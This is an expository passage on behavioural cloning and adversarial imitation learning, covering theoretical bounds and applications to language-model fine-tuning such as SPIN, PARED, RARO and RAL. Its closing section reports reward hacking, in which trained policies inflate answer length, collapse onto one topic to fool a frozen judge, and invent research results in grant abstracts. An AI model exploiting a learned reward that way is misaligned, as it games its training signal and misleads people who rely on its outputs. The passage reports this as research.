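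However, ε measures different things in the two bounds. For cloning, it covers only mistakes in states the expert visits. For GAIL, it is the mismatch in occupancy measures, which already includes any unfamiliar states the learner has drifted into. The linear bound applies to any policy with a small mismatch, including a cloned one. GAIL's advantage is that it tries to reduce this mismatch directly, but the bound assumes it succeeds. Xu, Li and Yu say that their result does not make GAIL better overall.

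There is also a proven bound for finite samples, which requires the true reward to equal a weighted sum of functions the discriminator can represent, plus a constant. A simple discriminator is easier to train reliably on few demonstrations, but it may miss important differences between policies. In the extreme case, a discriminator that can only output a constant cannot distinguish any two policies.

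Cloning sometimes has a smaller sample bound than GAIL. If the expert and the clone are both deterministic, and the expert's policy is among a finite number of candidates, cloning's bound falls in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of recorded state-action pairs. GAIL's bound includes a term that falls only in proportion to 1/√m. Ignoring constants and the complexity of the networks, cloning has the smaller bound once m exceeds 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 pairs for a discount factor γ of 0.99. In the experiments, which used three simulated robots and three expert trajectories for each, cloning did worse than GAIL as the discount factor approached 1. Cloning was competitive when there were many demonstrations.

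### Few demonstrations and fatal mistakes

General bounds can't explain why GAIL can match an expert on some walking tasks from a single trajectory. For a task with |S| states, H steps and N demonstrations, the standard argument bounds an adversarial learner's loss at about H√(|S|/N). If there are fewer demonstrations than states, this bound exceeds H, the largest possible loss.

Xu and colleagues (2022) explain the success for a class of tasks that generalises their two-step example. In these tasks, any action other than the expert's earns nothing and leads to a bad state from which the learner cannot return to a good one, while the expert's action can lead to any good state. Their learner, TV-AIL, minimises the total absolute difference between the learner's and expert's occupancy measures at each step, instead of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. They also assume that the expert never randomises,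 and that the learner knows the transition probabilities and finds the exact minimum.

Under these conditions, TV-AIL takes the expert's action in every good state at every step except possibly the last, even in states missing from the demonstrations. Its expected loss is at most a constant, however long the task is. In a simulation with 20 states, 1,000 steps and one demonstration, TV-AIL lost 0.71 on average, while cloning lost 998.87. All the episodes had the same length, so this success can't come from a bonus for longer episodes, which helps GAIL on some walking tasks.

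Xu and colleagues also tested Hopper, the one-legged robot, with one demonstration. The table gives the average shortfall from the expert's return over five runs. A negative number means the learner scored higher than the expert.

| Steps | Cloning | TV-AIL |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.6 | 15.9 |
| 500 | 571 | −5.5 |
| 1,000 | 2,543 | 33 |
| 2,000 | 6,241 | −32 |

Cloning did at least as well on the shortest task and much worse on the others. Hopper resembles the theoretical tasks in that the robot can't recover from a fall, but a real or simulated robot can usually recover from a slightly wrong movement. The theory is therefore a plausible but unproven explanation for the result.

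The advantage disappears when actions don't affect later states. Xu and colleagues prove that TV-AIL's loss can grow in proportion to H if the agent never leaves its starting state. Each step is then a separate imitation problem, and a mistake at one step produces no evidence at the next.

### The case for cloning

Foster and colleagues challenge the belief that cloning must suffer a quadratic penalty. They consider cloning with log loss, the maximum likelihood method described above. Let R be the largest possible total reward, n the number of complete demonstrations and |Π| the number of candidate policies. If the expert never randomises and is one of the candidates, then with probability at least 1 − δ the clone's loss is at most

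8R · ln(2|Π|/δ) / n.

The number of steps, H, does not appear in this formula. If each step can earn up to 1, R = H and the bound grows linearly with H, but if the task gives a single reward for success, both R and the bound stay fixed.

The argument counts trajectories that contain a mistake instead of counting individual mistakes.

1. The clone's loss is at most R times the probability that it departs from the expert somewhere in a trajectory.
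2. This probability is the same whether the expert or the clone is acting, because their trajectories do not separate until the first disagreement.
3. Log loss keeps this probability low by making the clone's whole distribution of trajectories close to the expert's.

The third step is easiest to see when no candidate policy randomises, because a single disagreement with a recorded action then rules a candidate out. A policy that makes at least one mistake on 5 per cent of trips has only a 0.6 per cent chance of matching all of 100 demonstrations, whether each trip has ten steps or 10,000. In the earlier table, the clone that made a mistake at the start of every trip lost everything, but a single demonstration would have ruled it out. The clone that failed throughout one trip in 100 is harder to detect, but it loses little.

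Foster and colleagues also prove that no method can achieve slower than linear growth on every such task, even if it knows the dynamics and can query the expert. Their proof uses a task with two states, two actions and two candidate policies. GAIL may do better than cloning on a particular task, but under these assumptions it can't guarantee that the loss grows more slowly with H across all tasks.

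The assumptions matter because each can fail in practice.

- **One policy for all steps.** The number of candidates must not grow with the length of the task, as when one network chooses every action. If the clone learns a separate policy for each step, ln |Π| grows in proportion to H, and the quadratic penalty returns when every step carries a reward.
- **A policy class that contains the expert.** If the best candidate still makes mistakes on a share ε of steps, the loss can again include a term of RHε. A clone that cannot observe something the expert uses, such as a mirror, may have this problem however many demonstrations it gets.
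- **An expert who never randomises.** With a random expert, the error generally falls only in proportion to 1/√n, and the number of demonstrations needed can grow with H². If no single choice changes the expected return by much, growth is linear again.

The case of a random expert is especially relevant to MCE IRL, which assumes that the expert is soft-optimal and therefore randomises. But Foster and colleagues' lower bound for random experts also applies to methods that interact with the expert, so the difficulty is not specific to cloning.

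In experiments by Foster and colleagues, the clone used the same network design as the expert, so it could represent the expert's policy. With total reward scaled to stay constant, longer tasks made little difference to the clone's performance on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. On a task that required closing brackets in the right order, the clone did worse as the sequences grew longer. They attribute this to the expert's policy becoming more complex.

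### Whether the results conflict

The theorems are compatible. The quadratic bound takes the error rate per step as given, while Foster and colleagues study what kinds of error remain after fitting whole trajectories. In the 2022 comparison, cloning uses a separate policy for each step, and Foster and colleagues also find a quadratic penalty in that case.

That choice has a large effect. In the two-step example, the second episode shows the expert's action in state 2, but a clone with a separate rule for each step can't use it at the first step. A clone with one rule for both steps would copy the action and lose nothing. In the simulation with 20 states, if the expert moves evenly among the 19 good states, a demonstration of 1,000 steps shows each of them about 53 times. A clone with a single rule could learn the expert's action in all of them, but separate rules for 1,000 steps get only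 one example each.

The Hopper results are harder to dismiss in this way, because cloning did badly there too. But Foster and colleagues' bound gives no useful guarantee for a single demonstration. Even for a table of 20 states and two actions, the bound only falls below R, the most that the clone could lose, with more than 140 demonstrations (at δ = 0.05). The evidence for adversarial imitation is strongest when demonstrations are very scarce and mistakes are hard to undo. With plenty of data and a network that can represent the expert's policy, cloning is competitive and much simpler.

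### Starting from a cloned policy and reward

CoPT-AIL, a 2026 method by Xu and colleagues, starts adversarial training from a cloned policy π and the reward ln π. That reward can be useful even if the cloned policy performs badly, because the policy's errors compound over many consecutive actions, while the reward is computed for one state-action pair at a time.

Their theorem applies to tasks with finitely many states and a soft-optimal expert. With |A| actions, N demonstrations and K rounds of training, the contribution of the initial reward to the final loss is at most about

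C · |S| · |A| · H² / (KN),

leaving out constants and logarithms. Here C is the largest ratio, over all states and steps, between how often the clone and the expert visit a state. If the expert ends up on the verge at some step on one trip in 1,000 and the clone does so on one in ten, C is at least 100. The guarantee is therefore weakest when the clone drifts far from the expert, which is also when it most needs help. Another term in the bound depends on the number of demonstrations but not on K, so more practice can't make up for having too few demonstrations.

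Xu and colleagues tested CoPT-AIL on eight simulated control tasks, with three runs per task. It learned at least as fast as the earlier adversarial methods on all eight and needed much less practice on four. Starting from a cloned policy alone was about as fast as starting from scratch, and training was unstable on two tasks. These results support their explanation that a random initial reward wastes much of the benefit of cloning, although the experts were trained programs, not people.

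### What each method needs

The table describes the standard versions of the three methods.

| | Behavioural cloning | MCE IRL | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics or simulator | Neither | Transition probabilities; sampling versions use a simulator or robot | A simulator or the real environment |
| Features | No reward features | Usually a chosen list; a neural network can replace it | None; the discriminator learns from states and actions |
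| Interaction during training | None | None if the transition probabilities are known | Extensive |
| Expert data | Often more, especially for long tasks with fatal mistakes | Little if a few well-chosen features describe the reward | Often a few trajectories on simulated robots |
| Reward at the end | None beyond the logarithm of the policy | Yes, but not a unique one | None meant for reuse |

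## Both methods applied to language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. After learning to predict large amounts of text, the model usually trains on prompts paired with good answers from people or a stronger model. These answers are demonstrations, so researchers have tried both MaxEnt IRL and GAIL on them.

### Writing as a decision process

The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, the action is the next token, and the transition adds that token to the text. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes supervised fine-tuning as the first step after general training. This step maximises the total log-probability of the recorded tokens, which makes it behavioural cloning.

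When a language model generates text, each action has one certain outcome. Only one path leads to each state, because the state contains every earlier token, whereas the driver could reach B by three routes.

This removes several earlier difficulties. Without random outcomes, the 2008 path formula and the causal version agree. The learner can practice by generating more text, so it doesn't need a robot or an unknown simulator. A policy also can't lose patterns that span several steps, as the courier's did, because the state records them. Matching how often the expert visits each state and action is then the same as matching the distribution of whole answers. These advantages hold for a single answer to a prompt, but outcomes are random again if the model has to wait for replies from a user or a website.

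The reward remains ambiguous for language models. If the expert is soft-optimal, an answer's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. With unlimited data, an observer could work out this total for every answer, up to one constant for each prompt, but not how the total divides among the tokens. Limiting rewards to states, as AIRL does, doesn't help, because only one path leads to each state, so a reward for the text so far can express anything that a reward for the last token can. The constant doesn't affect comparisons between answers to the same prompt, but the division matters for scoring an unfinished answer. Rankings of answers leave a similar ambiguity. Zeng and colleagues note that in general no unique reward best fits preference data unless the observer already knows the reward of one reference answer, which plays the same role as the economists' anchor action.

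The demonstrations are also very sparse. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the size of Llama 3's, there are about 10⁵¹ possible texts of ten tokens, and a training set may contain only one answer per prompt. A policy that matched the training set exactly would always give that answer, although the expert could have written many others. A discriminator can often distinguish the model's text from the expert's by length, formatting or frequently used words, and a policy that removes these differences may be no better at answering the question.

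Many of the methods below replace entropy with a penalty for departing from a reference model, usually the model at the start of training. The best policy is then

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β),

where x is the prompt, y is the answer and β sets the strength of the penalty. Maximum entropy alone would favour an even spread over all strings of tokens, nearly all of them gibberish. With the penalty, the default is whatever the reference model already writes, and the inferred reward measures how the expert departs from it. Suppose the reference model gives a curt answer 90 per cent of the time and a polite one 10 per cent, while the expert gives each half the time. With β = 0.1, the polite answer's reward must be higher by 0.1 × ln 9, or about 0.22. If the reference model had been polite half the time, the same expert would appear to have no preference.

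### Three early methods

*TextGAIL* (Wu, Li and Yu, 2021) applies GAIL to text by treating the prompt as the state and the whole answer as a single action. Every episode therefore has one step, which removes GAIL's bonus for longer episodes. However, the discriminator gives only one reward per answer, so the generator gets no indication of which words helped. Good answers are also hard to find by trial and error because there are so many possible answers. *TextGAIL* therefore adds imitation replay, which also trains the generator on the human texts. As in GAIL, the reward serves only to train the generator.

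Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, has no separate discriminator. In each round, the current model π_old answers the training prompts. A new copy π then learns to make the score

β ln(π(y | x)/π_old(y | x))

higher for the expert's answer than for the old model's. This score is the reward, so a single network acts as both policy and discriminator. Adding up the scores from all rounds gives β times the log-ratio of the final model to the first one, which contains nothing beyond the two policies. Chen and colleagues compared SPIN with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. SPIN's first round did about as well as DPO with 62,000 new examples, and its second round did better on most benchmarks.

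Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, adapted inverse soft Q-learning. For each recorded token a, with s′ as the text after adding it, their method minimises

−ln π(a | s) + λ [ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ v(s′)]².

The first term is the usual supervised fine-tuning loss. The bracket is the reward for which π is soft-optimal with value v. The method is therefore cloning plus a penalty on the square of this implied reward, and setting λ to zero gives plain cloning. The value v(s) comes from the network's logits. Adding a constant to all the logits doesn't change the probabilities, so ordinary training leaves v(s) arbitrary, while the penalty ties it to the value of the next state.

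This method is closer to MaxEnt IRL than to GAIL, because it relies on the soft Bellman equations and produces a reward. Wulfmeier and colleagues describe their analysis of that reward as a first step towards using it in later training. The squared penalty works much like the least-squares rule of Belomestny and colleagues, so the reward it selects may not be the expert's.

The experiments used models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters on tasks that included summarising news and solving school maths problems. With T5 models, the gains over supervised fine-tuning were small but consistent, and clearest in maths. Overall, the method did as well as supervised fine-tuning or better, and produced more varied answers. It doesn't require the model to generate text during training, so it adds little computation compared with methods that do.

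Their version of GAIL was harder to train. They started it from a fine-tuned model and kept the cloning loss in the objective. Even so, on news summaries, an entropy weight of 0.1 ruined the larger models trained with GAIL. It also ruined large models trained by supervised fine-tuning.

### Self-play as adversarial imitation

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, show that SPIN solves a version of GAIL's game between a policy and a reward. In their framework, standard SPIN minimises a KL divergence and a linear variant minimises the total difference between the two distributions of answers. But SPIN's reward has no upper limit, so one unusual pair of answers can have a very large effect. In their experiments, the size of SPIN's training gradient began near 10,000 and then collapsed to about 0.0001.

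Their alternative, SPIF, trains the log-ratio score towards a fixed positive number, 1/c, on the expert's answers and towards −1/c on the old model's. If we ignore the penalties for changing too quickly, the ideal reward is (1 − 2D)/c, where D is the best discriminator's probability that the answer came from the learner, so the reward stays between −1/c and 1/c. Li and colleagues prove that smaller rewards give a better bound on the distance from equilibrium. The bound applies to an average over all rounds, but in practice people use the last model.

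They trained three models on 50,000 conversations from the UltraChat dataset and tested them on four benchmarks of knowledge and common sense. The table gives the average score over the four.

| Model | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | SPIN, 3 rounds | SPIF, 1 round | SPIF, 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 63.2 | 64.9 | 64.8 | 65.6 | 66.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.2 | 64.3 | 64.5 | 64.4 | 65.5 |
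| Qwen3-14B | 72.9 | 73.3 | 73.4 | 73.4 | 74.0 |

SPIN was practically no better than supervised fine-tuning. SPIF gained 0.7 to 1.8 points after three rounds, but two of the three models gained almost nothing after one. Each round generates a new answer to every prompt, which supervised fine-tuning doesn't do, so these results don't show a gain at equal compute. Like SPIN, SPIF is closer to GAIL than to maximum entropy IRL, and the only reward it leaves is a ratio of policies.

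### A reward built from eight features

In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) wanted a reward that people could read. Their method, PARED, describes each answer by eight numbers: scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from another language model, the shares of five topics, and the length. A logistic classifier takes these numbers, their squares and their pairwise products, 44 terms in all, and converts their weighted sum to a probability, D. The reward is ln(1 − D).

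PARED combines the two methods. Wiliński and colleagues prove that the best classifier of this form does no better than chance exactly when the expert and the policy have the same average for each of the 44 terms. PARED therefore aims to match feature expectations, as MaxEnt IRL does with a linear reward. It trains the policy as GAIL does, refitting the classifier as the policy changes. It updates the policy with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those with above-average rewards, so the undetermined constant for each prompt has no effect.

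The demonstrations were 4,000 answers by GPT-5.1, half written for adults and half for children. The policy was trained from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and another language model judged its answers against those of the original model. The table gives the percentage of comparisons the trained policy won, excluding ties. "Direct scores" means reinforcement learning on the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores, without a classifier.

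| Method | Starting from the original model | Starting after supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 79.0% | – |
| DPO | 46.9% | 82.0% |
| Direct scores | 72.4% | 73.8% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 85.8% |

PARED improved on supervised fine-tuning when applied after it, but did worse when used in its place. With only 500 demonstrations, PARED did better in both cases, winning about 65 per cent of comparisons, while supervised fine-tuning won 57.9 per cent.

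Supervised fine-tuning and PARED didn't use equal compute. Supervised fine-tuning made one pass through the demonstrations, while PARED took 1,250 steps of reinforcement learning on newly generated answers. Comparing PARED with the direct scores is fairer because both had the same number of steps, but the result depends on the model. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Gemma 3-4B after supervised fine-tuning, the direct scores won 75.9 per cent of comparisons and PARED won 61.8 per cent.

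Closer imitation also can't explain the gain after fine-tuning. On the Qwen model, one measure of the distance between the policy's features and the expert's rose from 0.0075 to 0.0236 during PARED training, even though the judge preferred the resulting answers. The reward evidently pushed the policy past the demonstrations rather than towards them.

PARED produces a reward that other programs can use. In one test, a classifier chose the best of 16 answers by a different model, GPT-OSS-20B, and its choice beat a random alternative 58.2 per cent of the time. But the researchers had fitted this classifier to separate the demonstrations from GPT-OSS-20B's answers. Its weights reflect how that model differs from the expert, so another model would need new weights.

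### Learning to reason from answers alone

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, but most recorded answers come without reasoning. This gives adversarial methods an advantage that they lack in ordinary imitation. Supervised fine-tuning would have to compute the probability of the expert's answer by summing over every line of reasoning that could lead to it, which is impossible in practice. Training on the answers alone teaches the model to skip the reasoning. An adversarial method can compare only the answers and leave the reasoning unconstrained, much as imitation from observation compares positions without data on muscle forces.

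In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) start from the formula for the best policy under a penalty for moving away from the reference model. They then look for the reward whose best policy makes the expert's answers most probable. The resulting update is the same as in MaxEnt IRL, apart from a factor of 1/β.

In practice, their method, RARO, works more like GAIL. One language model serves as both the policy and the critic, and the critic, like the policy, reasons before it answers. Training became unstable when the critic judged single answers. If the policy imitates the expert perfectly, the critic can only guess, so equally good answers earn 0 or 1 at random. Cai and colleagues therefore show the critic an expert answer and a policy answer to the same question and allow it to choose a tie, which earns both the critic and the policy a set reward. They also keep old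 answers in a replay buffer so that the critic can still detect exploits the policy used earlier. Training leaves no separate reward function, because the critic shares its weights with the policy and compares answers instead of scoring them.

The baselines included supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning on reasoning that the model had added to the expert's answers, and three rounds of DPO. With a model of 1.5 billion parameters, RARO beat methods without an answer checker by 13.7 percentage points on Countdown, a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24. With 7 billion parameters, it gained 8.2 points on maths problems and 19.1 points in how often GPT-5 preferred its poems to the expert's. All methods had the same data, but RARO also has to generate reasoning and verdicts throughout training, so the gains don't show that it would do better with equal compute.

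*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) presents RAL, the closest of these methods to GAIL. RAL uses a separate judge, which can be much larger than the policy. The judge receives one answer without its reasoning and estimates the probability, 1 − D, that the answer came from the reference set. This probability is the policy's only reward, except that badly formatted answers get zero. It has the same shape as SPIF's ideal reward and is also bounded.

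The table compares RAL with supervised fine-tuning and with reinforcement learning that uses an exact check of each answer as the reward. All the models are from the Qwen3 family. The first and last rows give accuracy. The second row gives the average reward, which includes partial credit for programs that run but fail.

| Task | Policy and judge size | Supervised fine-tuning | Exact check | RAL |
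|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying four-digit numbers | 0.6B and 4B | 0.5% | 93.8% | 94.9% |
| Countdown as a coding task | 1.7B and 32B | 44.9% | 85.8% | 87.8% |
| Working out a molecule's formula from its structure | 8B and 32B | 94.5% | 67.9% | 81.6% |

Cloning did far worse than RAL in the first row, but the fine-tuned model had to write the product directly, while RAL's model could work it out first. The gap therefore shows the value of reasoning more than that of adversarial training. On the chemistry task, where direct answers work well, supervised fine-tuning beat both reinforcement learning methods.

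RAL also used far more computation than supervised fine-tuning. In the multiplication experiment, the policy generated about three million answers from 20,000 references, and the judge was nearly seven times the policy's size. Bou and colleagues ran supervised fine-tuning until it stopped improving, so more of it would probably not have helped. This makes RAL's gain on the first two tasks believable, even though the methods did not use equal compute. On multiplication, RAL matched the exact-check baseline within the margin of error, but it trained for longer.

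Besides the references, the judge had instructions that listed the rules for a valid Countdown solution and, for multiplication, described the reference as the exact product. A capable judge could therefore check some answers itself. This may explain why larger judges did better, and it makes the method less surprising than learning arithmetic purely from examples would be.

The judge might be reusable. On multiplication, its scores still varied with the size of the error even when it could barely distinguish the policy's answers from the references. But Bou and colleagues use it only for training and note that it isn't needed afterwards.

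### Exploiting the learned reward

A policy can raise a learned reward without imitating the expert any better. PARED's readable weights help explain one case, in which Wiliński and colleagues fitted the classifier once and froze it while they trained the fine-tuned Qwen model. The classifier put positive weights on length, and the average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, a random expert answer had only a 7.6 per cent chance of getting a higher classifier score than a random answer from the policy.

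Refitting the classifier on the policy's recent answers kept the average length near 650 tokens. The policy then won 85.8 per cent of comparisons with the original model, against 58.1 per cent with the frozen classifier. Removing length from the features worked about as well, with the policy winning roughly 84 per cent whether the classifier was refitted or frozen. The researchers could choose that remedy because they could see which feature caused the problem, which is much harder when the discriminator is a large neural network. They also cite work by Damani and colleagues, in which discriminators given whole stories exploited length and made training unstable, while those given summaries were steadier.

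Bou and colleagues saw a stranger failure with a frozen language model as the judge. The policy wrote abstracts of research papers, and the judge, which was told that the real abstracts were biomedical, had to pick the real one from a pair. The reward rose steadily during training, but by the end 125 of 128 abstracts were about the effects of microplastics on Pacific oysters. With a judge that kept learning, the abstracts stayed varied and nearly all were biomedical. The two judges were different models with different instructions, so this comparison is weaker evidence for refitting than the PARED experiment.

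RAL skips most of the judge's updates while the judge's accuracy is above a threshold, such as 75 per cent, to keep it from learning too fast. For their hardest task, writing grant proposal abstracts from titles alone, Bou and colleagues also mixed old answers into the judge's training data and took rewards from a slowly changing average of past judges. A penalty kept the policy near its starting point. The policy's success at fooling other judges still fluctuated during training.

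Biomedical researchers mistook the final generated grant abstracts for real ones in 55 per cent of comparisons, up from 44 per cent before training. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Five other language models made the same mistake 35 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for supervised fine-tuning. But the trained model can invent preliminary results, whereas real applicants describe results they have. One generated abstract describes a study that never took place, in which a new nanomedicine protected mice from kidney injury better than a leading drug candidate. The judge could not penalise this because it was given only the title and the abstract, and a real abstract would contain the same kind of claim. Bou and colleagues suggest giving both the policy and the judge actual research results to work from.
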